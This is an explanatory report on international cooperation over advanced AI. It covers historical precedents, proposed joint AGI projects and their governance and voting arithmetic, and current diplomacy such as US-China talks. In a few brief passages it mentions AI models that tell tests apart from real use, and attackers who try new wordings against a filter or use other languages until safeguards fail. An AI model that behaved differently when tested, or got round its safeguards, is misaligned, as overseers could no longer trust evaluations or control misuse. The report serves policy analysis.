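In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda, where John Sulston from Britain and Robert Waterston from the US proposed releasing data immediately. Under the resulting Bermuda Principles, large laboratories would put every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters online, preferably within a day. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces this practice to earlier work on the DNA of a worm. Daily release helped laboratories find mistakes early and avoid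 sequencing the same stretch twice. Because the sequence was already public, it was also harder to patent a gene without knowing what it did.

Not everyone agreed. Maynard Olson, a leading American geneticist, boycotted the meeting. He thought that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours just to find out whether its machine was working properly. Official reports called the vote in Bermuda unanimous, but some participants remembered dissent.

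The rule spread because two funders, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing. Germany's research ministry had promised a group of German companies three months of privileged access before publication, on top of up to six months of secrecy for the researchers. In March 1997 American officials warned that Germany would not really be part of the project if it kept this policy. The head of the German sequencing group also threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories from the policy. Japan received a letter with a similar warning that year, and China joined in 1999 on condition that it released data daily.

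The same rule disadvantaged some countries more than others. American law allowed inventors to apply for a patent up to a year after publication, while in Europe publication could immediately rule out a patent. Compliance was also looser than the Principles called for. In 1997 some laboratories still released data only every three months, and Japan never adopted a written policy. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that rapid release mattered more in practice than daily release.

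In May 1998 the American geneticist Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the genome faster and more cheaply than the public project. It planned to release data every three months, sell subscriptions to its database and patent some genes. Celera could use everything the public project published. Congress held a hearing on whether taxpayers should keep paying for the public version, and Francis Collins, who led the American part of the project, argued that a company could change its mind about access at any time.

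The public project survived and sped up. It concentrated the work in five large centres, adopted the same new machines as Celera and moved its target for a finished genome from 2005 to 2003. Both sides published drafts in 2001. Competition from Celera, which the project's openness had helped, made the collaboration more efficient. Free data also seems to have helped business. The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes released under the Bermuda Principles with genes that Celera had restricted. Maxson Jones and colleagues report that she found 20–30% more scientific citations for the freely available genes, and a similar advantage in developing diagnostic tests.

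### How publicity made encryption more trusted

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. By the 1990s the American standard from the 1970s was becoming too weak, because its keys were only 56 bits long, which allows about 72 quadrillion possibilities. In 1997 thousands of linked computers found a key in 96 days by trying one after another, and the next year a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours.

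The US government had already offered a replacement, but its design was secret, and officials with a court order could recover the keys. Five outside experts examined the secret method and found no significant weakness, but this changed few minds. Then in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a flaw in the system for recovering keys. Smid (2021) recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that companies also doubted foreigners would buy products that American officials could unlock.

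The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Smid led the work, therefore held a contest. It consulted the public on the rules before anyone entered, required the winner to give up royalties and published every design. Designers in 12 countries submitted 15 complete entries. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, helped analyse the entries but chose not to submit one. If it had won, outsiders might have thought the contest was rigged.

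Cryptographers spent two years attacking the designs and reported weaknesses in five of them. At the last of three conferences, the designers of the five finalists told NIST's staff which rival entry they would choose. Four named Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, though they wanted it to scramble the data a few more times. NIST picked it in October 2000 over entries from IBM and other American teams, and made it the official standard in 2001.

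By 2019 NIST's testing programme had approved more than 5,700 products using AES, compared with fewer than 700 for the old standard over 30 years. The NSA accepted AES for secret government information in 2003. NIST estimates the economic benefit at $250 billion or more over 20 years, extrapolating from 169 survey responses to whole industries. For the 74 organisations that gave usable figures alone, the benefits were still nearly 29 times the costs, a net gain of about $845 million.

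Publishing a design helps only if its sponsors listen to critics. In 2006, through a less open process, NIST approved a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. Outside researchers showed the following year that the method could contain a backdoor, but NIST didn't withdraw it until 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened the suspicion.

Encryption is unusually well suited to openness because the key can be the only secret. An attacker who knows exactly how AES works still can't read a message without the key. Most AI safeguards have no equivalent, so someone with a copy of a filter that blocks dangerous requests can test new wordings on it until one gets through. AI developers could still publish the tests and standards that a filter has to meet, and invite outsiders to attack it under supervision.

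### Which features went with success?

In most of the successful projects, somebody had the power to settle disputes. The US did on the space station and in Intelsat's early years, two funders did in the genome project, and NIST chose the encryption standard. ITER's seven governments have to agree on major decisions, and the project is the most delayed and troubled of the six. CERN is a partial exception because no country dominates it, although its managers have their own budget and staff.

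Most of the projects also separated what members shared from what they most wanted to protect. Intelsat's members shared satellites and ground stations while the US controlled the rockets. The space station's partners needed to know how the modules connected, but not how to build each other's engines. This separation would be harder in an AGI project, because the model would be both the shared product and the most sensitive secret.

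Whether cooperation with Russia survived the war in Ukraine depended more on how hard Russia was to replace than on how peaceful the work was. CERN continued without its Russian partners, while the space station and ITER kept theirs. A collaboration on AI safety that either side could leave without loss would probably not survive a serious crisis.

Outside competition also seems to have helped. AT&T's plans gave the US a reason to set up Intelsat quickly, and Celera pushed the genome project to finish sooner. ITER had no serious competitor for most of its history.

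But six cases can't show which of these features mattered, especially since several usually occurred together. The cases are also famous largely because they produced something. In the 1960s, Britain, France and Germany each built one stage of a rocket called Europa. It never put a satellite into orbit, and they abandoned it in the early 1970s. The space station's hardware was also divided up by country, and anyone who looked only at that case might think the approach works well.

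None of these projects tested what would be hardest about collaborating on AGI. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat's founding, and China has never been a partner in the space station. Russia joined the station when it was too poor to compete seriously. The US and China work together on ITER, but its partners expect to wait decades for a commercial reactor, whereas an AI company can sell a new model as soon as it is ready.

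## What would a joint AGI project look like, and could it be set up?

Plans for a joint project are usually called "CERN for AI", but the name covers very different institutions. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said the world will need a CERN for AGI to coordinate safety research between countries, though only "at some point in the future". In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, the European Commission president used the comparison for "gigafactories", large computing centres that European companies and researchers would share. Many European AI researchers think the comparison doesn't fit. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* points out that CERN is based on a treaty, takes only public money and answers to neither industry nor the Commission.

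Other plans go well beyond safety research or shared computers. One would create a world monopoly on advanced AI, another would gradually merge the leading companies' efforts, a third would give Europe its own laboratory, and a fourth would pool the resources of the US and its allies.

### A monopoly, a merger and a European laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making a single organisation the only lawful developer of advanced AI in the world. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Cloud-computing companies would block larger training runs, governments would check each other's enforcement, and export controls would keep advanced chips from countries that refused to sign.

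MAGIC's scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they could slowly build stronger models; otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work on computers cut off from the internet, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both the US and China. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. The first products would be narrow tools for science and medicine, which MAGIC could give to every member because an extra copy costs almost nothing.

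Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address how to persuade governments to agree to any of this. They also acknowledge that safety work at MAGIC could backfire. For example, a method that gets the same performance from a smaller, easier-to-understand model might make the largest models much stronger if it leaked. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

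In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, proposes starting with a few willing companies and countries and letting the group grow. Members would first design chips and data centres that even a major power couldn't break into. Next they would work together on safety and agree on how to scale AI up. They would build AI far beyond human abilities only after these steps, and they would distribute smaller versions of it around the world. Security comes first because if members pooled their best methods before securing them, thieves would probably steal them. Brundage hopes the project would eventually get so far ahead that it could take its time over safety, and that a careless rival couldn't catch up even by skipping every precaution.

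The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, proposed the European laboratory. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that it would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Its members would be EU countries and close partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Outside teams would do most of the less sensitive research, and in-house teams would handle work that a thief could turn into a weapon. The laboratory would publish its early models freely, license riskier ones to approved companies and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, where customers could use them but not copy them. Member governments would set the strategy, and companies could only advise. Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to be able to lead the field eventually, but not necessarily from the start.

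| Plan | Members | Must others stop? | What it would build |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state, ideally led by the US and China | Yes, above 10²⁴ operations | Provably safe models, then stronger ones |
| Brundage | A growing group of companies and countries | No, but they would fall behind | AI far beyond human abilities, after security and safety work |
| CFG | European countries and close partners | No | Reliable general-purpose AI |
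| Forethought | The US and eight allies, with others invited | Members must, above 10²⁷ operations | AGI, then superintelligence |

Forethought's compute limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, partly because developers now use far more compute than in 2023. Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower their limit over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Any treaty that sets a fixed compute limit will need frequent revision.

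### Who would own "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought gives the most detailed plan for pooling Western resources. It calls the proposed organisation "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite network in which the US initially held most of the votes. The plan is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the world's chip industry depends on their companies. Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because its presence would make China less likely to join. Any country could buy shares later, and so could large companies.

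The shares would be divided like this:

- US: 52%
- The other eight founders: 15% between them
- States in good standing: 10%
- Later buyers, including companies: 23%

The organisation would pay one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would fund training runs three to ten times larger than the companies could otherwise afford. Members would need its permission to train their own models using more than 10²⁷ operations, and would have to let it check that they weren't teaching those models to automate AI research.

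### Counting the votes

Each country's votes would match its shares, and companies would get no votes. Ordinary decisions would need more than half of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. Major decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, deciding what values to train into it, releasing it and publishing its weights.

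Suppose the eight smaller founders hold equal shares of 1.875% each. Suppose also that the 10% for states in good standing carries no votes, since the draft treaty describes influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If other countries buy the whole 23%, 90% of all shares will carry votes.

Next year's research budget would be an ordinary decision. The US has 52 of the 90 points, or 58%, so it could pass the budget even if every other country opposed it.

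Publishing the model's weights would be a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the 90 points, or 60. The US has 52, so it would need another 8. Four smaller founders have only 7.5 between them, but five have 9.4. Those five and the US also make six countries, so the proposal would pass both tests. The US could block any major decision, because all the other countries together have only 38 points.

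The result changes if companies buy the 23%, because their shares carry no votes. It then depends on whether the total includes non-voting shares, and the draft treaty doesn't settle this.

| Who buys the 23%? | Points in the total | US share | Votes to pass an ordinary decision | Votes to pass a major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 90 | 58% | US alone | US and 8 more points |
| Companies, if only voting shares count | 67 | 78% | US alone | US alone |
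| Companies, if all shares count | 100 | 52% | US alone | US and all eight other founders |

In the middle case, only the six-founder requirement would stop the US from publishing the weights alone. Forethought's main proposal includes that requirement, but its draft treaty leaves it out, so under the draft the US could make every decision alone until other countries had bought more than 11 points. This might last for years, since the organisation would sell its shares in stages. In the bottom case, New Zealand could veto any major decision. A real treaty would have to say which shares count, and the founders would probably argue about that for a long time.

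### Split weights and shared off-switches

Members' votes would matter little if one member could take the model and leave. Forethought worries most that the US might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI, since half of them would be on US territory. The plan has two safeguards against this.

The organisation would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a piece of the key, so that the weights could be unlocked only if six founders agreed. Cryptographers have known for decades how to split a key like this, but Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible". A model in use is much harder to protect than a stored one, because chips have to decrypt the weights to run it. Some chips have a protected area for this, but when Brundage wrote his plan, these areas were too small for a full-sized commercial model.

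This safeguard could also work against the US. If each founder's piece counts equally, any six of the smaller founders could unlock the weights without American consent. The US seems very unlikely to pay for more than half of the project on those terms.

The second safeguard is an off-switch for the data centres, which the leaders of every founding country could use. Forethought doesn't specify whether one country could use it alone. If so, Canada could stop the project even if it lacked the votes to do so, but it could also use the switch over an unrelated dispute with Washington. Shutting down the data centres also wouldn't erase the model weights, and a government that planned to seize a data centre would presumably disable the switch first.

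### What countries would get for staying out

Countries could benefit without joining. To be in good standing, a country must not train models above the limit without permission, must let others verify that it hasn't, and must not attack members, including by cyberattack. In return, it could use the organisation's models cheaply, with some restrictions, and trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty.

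The organisation would divide half of the 10% equally among these countries and the other half by population. If 180 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would get about 0.08% of the profits. That might still be a lot of money if AGI did most of the world's work. Countries that broke the rules would get nothing, and members would stop all AI-related trade with them.

The draft treaty lists the right to buy the most advanced chips only as a benefit of membership. A country in good standing would therefore depend on the organisation's models and have little prospect of building its own.

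### Who could see inside

"Intelsat for AGI" would be transparent mainly to its founders, who would sit on its board, hold pieces of the weights and vote on the model's values. Countries in good standing would have to prove that they were not doing certain things, but the draft treaty doesn't give them the right to inspect the organisation in return or require it to tell the public anything.

Brundage would keep the weights secret but not the project itself, because excessive secrecy would deprive it of outside criticism and alarm its rivals. He thinks the world should know who is allowed to change the AI's goals, for example, and that employees should be able to expose leaders who lie about it. Petropoulos and colleagues would require public progress reports, disclose the abilities of models still in training, and shut down any research programme that hid information without a good security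 reason. But they warn that public institutions often account for every small expense while nobody can explain why a programme exists.

MAGIC would have the most members but might reveal the least to outsiders. A joint project could leave outsiders knowing less than they do today, when competing companies publicly report their own accidents.

### Europe's new laboratory

On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland announced that they are setting up the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). EFAI will combine public computing power with private investment in a research laboratory.

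The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, but much of this isn't cash. According to Libnanews, private partners have pledged €800 million over five years in cash, computing time and engineering help. They include AMD, an American chip maker, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. Nobody has published how much of the total is cash. The private pledge to EFAI averages €160 million a year. By comparison, The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* reports that big US technology companies plan to spend more than $600 billion on data centres this year.

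The seven governments are also considering whether to provide 100 million hours of computing a year for five years on graphics processors, the chips that train AI. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. In early 2025, Petropoulos and colleagues noted that OpenAI and others were already building clusters of more than 100,000 top chips. The governments haven't said which machines they would offer, or whether researchers could use enough of them at once for a large training run.

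EFAI will have two parts. A consortium of governments will hold the public computing time, and it will own a non-profit laboratory that hires the researchers and chooses the projects. Scientists and entrepreneurs on an advisory committee will help pick the laboratory's leaders and first research topics. The founders want other countries to join, and they plan to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Before then, they must create both bodies, find a director and reserve the computing time.

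Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as a laboratory for frontier models, but its announced research is less directly aimed at building them. It includes models that predict how a physical scene will change after an action, new ways for machines to learn, simulation, and tools for scientific discovery. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said in Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* that the next breakthroughs in AI must happen in Europe as well as be used there. A breakthrough in how machines learn could matter for AGI, but EFAI hasn't said it will build AGI and doesn't have the money to try with today's methods.

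None of the seven countries has agreed to stop training models on its own or to let the others inspect its companies. The founders say they favour open science, but they haven't decided which results, models or weights they will publish. EFAI is also meant to make Europe more competitive. At the end of the same summit, French President Emmanuel Macron said that Europeans "can win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). For now EFAI is a modest research laboratory that might become another competitor.

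Even so, it will be a useful trial of whether governments can run an AI laboratory together. If they can't agree on how to share computing time, they are unlikely to agree on who controls AGI. France, Germany and the Commission had already planned a similar non-profit, which they hoped to launch in early 2026. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* advised them to avoid decisions by consensus, protect sensitive research from spies and move computing time and money to the most promising projects, whichever country they came from.

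### Would one project be safer than several?

A single project would concentrate power that competing companies now hold separately. Forethought replies that a coalition is less likely than a single country to turn authoritarian, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. This argument is stronger for major decisions than for ordinary ones. Appointing managers isn't on the list of major decisions, so the US could presumably choose them alone, and they could do a great deal before anyone called a vote. But the realistic alternative may be a purely American project, in which other countries would have no vote.

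Governments might also run the project badly. Forethought accepts that bureaucracy could let rivals catch up or, worse, lead to mistakes that make people lose control of the AI. To avoid delays like ITER's, it proposes starting with a small group, giving the US control of routine matters and hiring companies that already know how to build models. MAGIC could move slowly, because nobody else would be allowed to race it. But Hausenloy and colleagues admit that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one, and suggest a network of up to nine laboratories as a compromise.

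A network would be harder to guard. Forethought's data centres would be too, since half would be outside the US and nine governments would be involved in protecting them. Competing companies aren't secure either, and a joint project could spend more on protection than any of them. Brundage would also divide the most valuable methods among different teams so that one spy or defector couldn't take everything. But he worries that outsiders would have no reason to trust the project if too few people understood all of it.

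The objection that a joint project would bring AGI sooner is correct, at least for Forethought's version, which depends on much larger training runs. In that proposal, an earlier AGI is a worthwhile trade for a developer far enough ahead to stop when necessary. But a large lead allows the developer to take precautions without ensuring that it will. If the members instead used their lead to get AGI first, they would have less time to prepare and gain no safety in return. MAGIC would avoid this by not building stronger models until it can prove that the current ones are safe. Nobody knows how to prove that, so its pause might never end.

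China is the hardest problem for a Western project. Forethought would invite it to buy shares but assumes that the US would not accept it as a founder. Even if China bought the entire 23% on offer, it would have 26% of the votes, too few to block a major decision without help from at least four of the smaller founders. It would hold no piece of the weights and no off-switch, yet it would have to give up independent frontier training. Cheap access to American models would not attract China much, because its own are nearly as good. American export controls already restrict its access to advanced chips, so the threat of losing that access is weaker.

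The Chinese government would probably see the project as an attempt to win the race with other countries' money. Forethought itself tells American readers that the plan would "entrench" US dominance in AI. A global project under the UN would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but Forethought considers it less feasible, and a dispute in the Security Council could paralyse it. MAGIC would have to include China from the start, because its worldwide ban would put Chinese companies in the lead if it didn't cover them.

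### Why the US might agree

Of these plans, only the European laboratory can work as intended without the US. Forethought suggests that the US might join to share the costs, recruit foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. US allies also have some leverage. The Netherlands, for instance, could refuse to supply the machines that print the most advanced chips, or threaten to sell them to China.

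Sharing costs is a weaker reason for a joint project when American companies can raise hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It would matter more if a single training run cost $1 trillion, which Forethought expects by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The allies' threats are hard to believe now, because carrying them out would damage their own companies and their defence ties with the US. Forethought thinks the threats would become more credible if governments believed that AGI was close and that whoever lacked it might lose all influence. It thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI instead as something on the scale of electricity or the internet.

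The chance of a joint project therefore depends mainly on a sudden change in political opinion, perhaps after a serious accident. Brundage complains that nobody has worked out a plan that politicians could adopt if that happened. This is a good reason to settle details now, such as which shares count towards two-thirds, even if the project seems remote.

### A laboratory or an inspectorate?

Many people who want international control of AI would rather start with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. They argue that the world already has plenty of AI research but little power to enforce limits. Unless its competitors were banned, a new laboratory would probably trail them by years and leave their behavior unchanged, and with a ban it would have to absorb companies whose heads can barely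 cooperate. They think agreeing on a few limits and appointing inspectors would be easier and would restrain the companies that have the most dangerous models. Hassabis has also called for an equivalent of the IAEA.

An inspectorate also has drawbacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most international proposals depend on technology that isn't yet reliable enough, such as chips that record how much computing they do and ways to check a training run without exposing its secrets. An inspectorate also gives countries little in return for their restraint, while a joint project can offer them profits, models and a vote. Nuclear history doesn't settle whether the inspectorate or the joint project should come first. The IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave its inspectors most of their present work.

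*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that several proposals include both an inspectorate and a joint AI project. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, describes a system in which only countries that accepted inspection could import large numbers of AI chips. A single international facility would do all frontier training, and the inspectorate would supervise the release of its models. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an inspectorate with national laws, a treaty on chips and a project led by the US and its allies.

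Whether inspections have to come first depends on what the laboratory is for. EFAI can start without inspectors because its members haven't promised to give anything up. Under MAGIC and "Intelsat for AGI", members would stop training frontier models independently and would need to know that others had stopped too, so these projects must include inspections that work before the ban begins. The inspectors would still be useful if the project later fell apart.

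## What do countries already share about advanced AI?

Countries share far less about advanced AI than a joint project would require. Scientists from many countries write joint reports on its risks, government institutes run some tests together, and the US and China have agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. None of these arrangements requires a company or government to disclose anything.

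### Scientific reports

The report the ministers in Seoul backed now appears about once a year as the *International AI Safety Report*. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make today's AI possible, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides its staff. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the US and China, nominated advisers, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries).

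The International AI Safety Report relies mainly on published research and doesn't recommend policies, which makes it easy for rival countries to take part. Even so, the US did not back the second edition, published in February 2026. That edition counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous ability.

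The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the US voting against. The panel must publish an annual summary on the non-military uses of AI. It may inform policy but not prescribe it, and it can't demand data from companies.

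The two bodies overlap a good deal. The UN panel gives a voice to countries that have no AI industry, while Bengio's group has more experience and focuses on the most capable systems. Both provide governments with information about what AI in general can do, but little about how far a particular rival has got. They therefore pose little of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found in openness about capabilities, but they also can't correct a government's overestimate of its rival.

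### Testing the same models

Government institutes have also tested models together. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU founded a network for this in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a founder. In December 2025 the members changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator.

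The network's first three exercises focused mostly on testing methods. In the first exercise, specialists from the United States, Britain and Singapore led trials of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They measured its general knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a document. Small differences in how the institutes set up a test could change the score.

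For the second exercise, which the members published in June 2025, testers gave two open-weight models thousands of prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against prompts written to get round them. The testers also used a language model to mark the answers, and found that people still had to check its marking.

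The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. Results in the cyber tests depended on settings such as how many attempts an agent got and how much text it could produce. If governments want to define a red line by a test score, they will have to agree on these settings first.

Open-weight models suit this kind of work because testers don't need a company's permission to use them. But the results reveal little about the strongest closed models. Foreign testers can get access to those only through separate agreements, such as the ones that gave British testers early access until the White House intervened in September 2026.

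### Scientists meeting without their governments

Chinese experts take part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that began in England in October 2023. Participants have included Bengio, the British-Canadian AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists. They publish nonbinding joint statements.

In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. For example, an AI should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they asked countries to prepare together for emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could check. The Singapore Consensus turned similar concerns into a research agenda.

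It is hard to tell how much these meetings influenced governments. But they continued through more than two years in which the US and China held no official talks on AI, and several subjects discussed at the meetings are now on the official agenda.

### Declarations that ask for more

Other governments have called for firmer arrangements. On September 22, 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked for mandatory testing before companies release frontier models, and for outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds.

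The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. The US and China, whose governments oversee the leading companies, did not sign, and neither did the UK, France, Japan or India. The statement is not legally binding.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that signed the Paris Call of November 9. According to Libnanews, developers promise to tell others about known risks and to build in ways to interrupt their models. Their tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

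The directory would be the most useful part if companies fill it, because testers could compare results from several developers in one place. But the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, and companies will presumably decide what is too sensitive to include. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could monitor models in different ways, which would make the results harder to compare.

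Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). His deadline falls during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, although his government did not join the September statement.

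China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it wants to base in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang presented China's plans at a conference there in July 2025. He called global AI governance fragmented and warned that technological monopolies and restrictions would make AI "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The speech came days after the Trump administration published a plan for American dominance in AI (Cairns, 2025, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*).

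The US is unlikely to join a body like this. When it agreed to talks with China, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). For now, the US is more willing to deal with China directly than through an international organisation.

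### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The US sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings calls this a mismatch. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans treated the talks as a specialised way to manage security risks, while the Chinese saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, rather like earlier talks on climate change.

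Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi did agree in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump replaced Biden. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the United States and China had reached. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went so long without official talks while incidents multiplied.

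Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal dialogue with an "incident line". Bessent also wanted protocols so that both sides could agree on the main dangers. He mentioned uncontrollable agents and hackers who don't work for any state, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

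Trump was less enthusiastic, writing on the day he received Xi at the White House that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Xi called in his own remarks for AI to remain "under human control". The two governments nevertheless announced the dialogue and the incident channel at the end of the visit.

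Trump also said he was "not looking to open it up", because the US was ahead by at least a year and perhaps two. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes both remarks. The measured lead is only about four to eight months.

### What each government says it agreed to

The two governments issued separate statements. China's was one page long and "light on details", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Bessent gave more detail on the American side in a November 10 speech in New York, which the Treasury released.

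| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Discuss risks and benefits |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents"; Bessent adds prompt alerts about serious ones | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |
| Tests before release | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Not listed |
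| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese Foreign Ministry kept using "AI". This probably makes little practical difference, since the American government uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

The difference over testing is more important. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said the two sides expected to share good practice in evaluating advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement "firmly in command". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary doesn't list these subjects. China may be willing to discuss them, but so far only the US has mentioned them.

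The two accounts may also cover different incidents. Bessent described each country warning the other about incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The phrase "AI-related incidents" in the Chinese statement could also include a criminal gang using somebody else's model. The statement is so short that the difference may be unintentional, but the two sides will need to agree on which incidents to report before they use the channel.

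Open-weight models also pose a problem for Bessent's version. If someone in a third country downloads a Chinese model and it breaks into an American hospital's computers, the incident involves a Chinese model, but the model's developer may not know about it. Most of the leading Chinese companies publish their weights, so this could happen often.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there on November 19. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

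The next day Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails". In September he had ruled out negotiating limits. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent was more specific on the same day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both phrases. The first is broader, since it would cover a computer's decision to jam an enemy drone and the second probably wouldn't.

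The Lima agreement was much narrower, but the decision it covered was clear. The two governments still have to decide which operations are "major" under the new understanding and what a human has to do to count as involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

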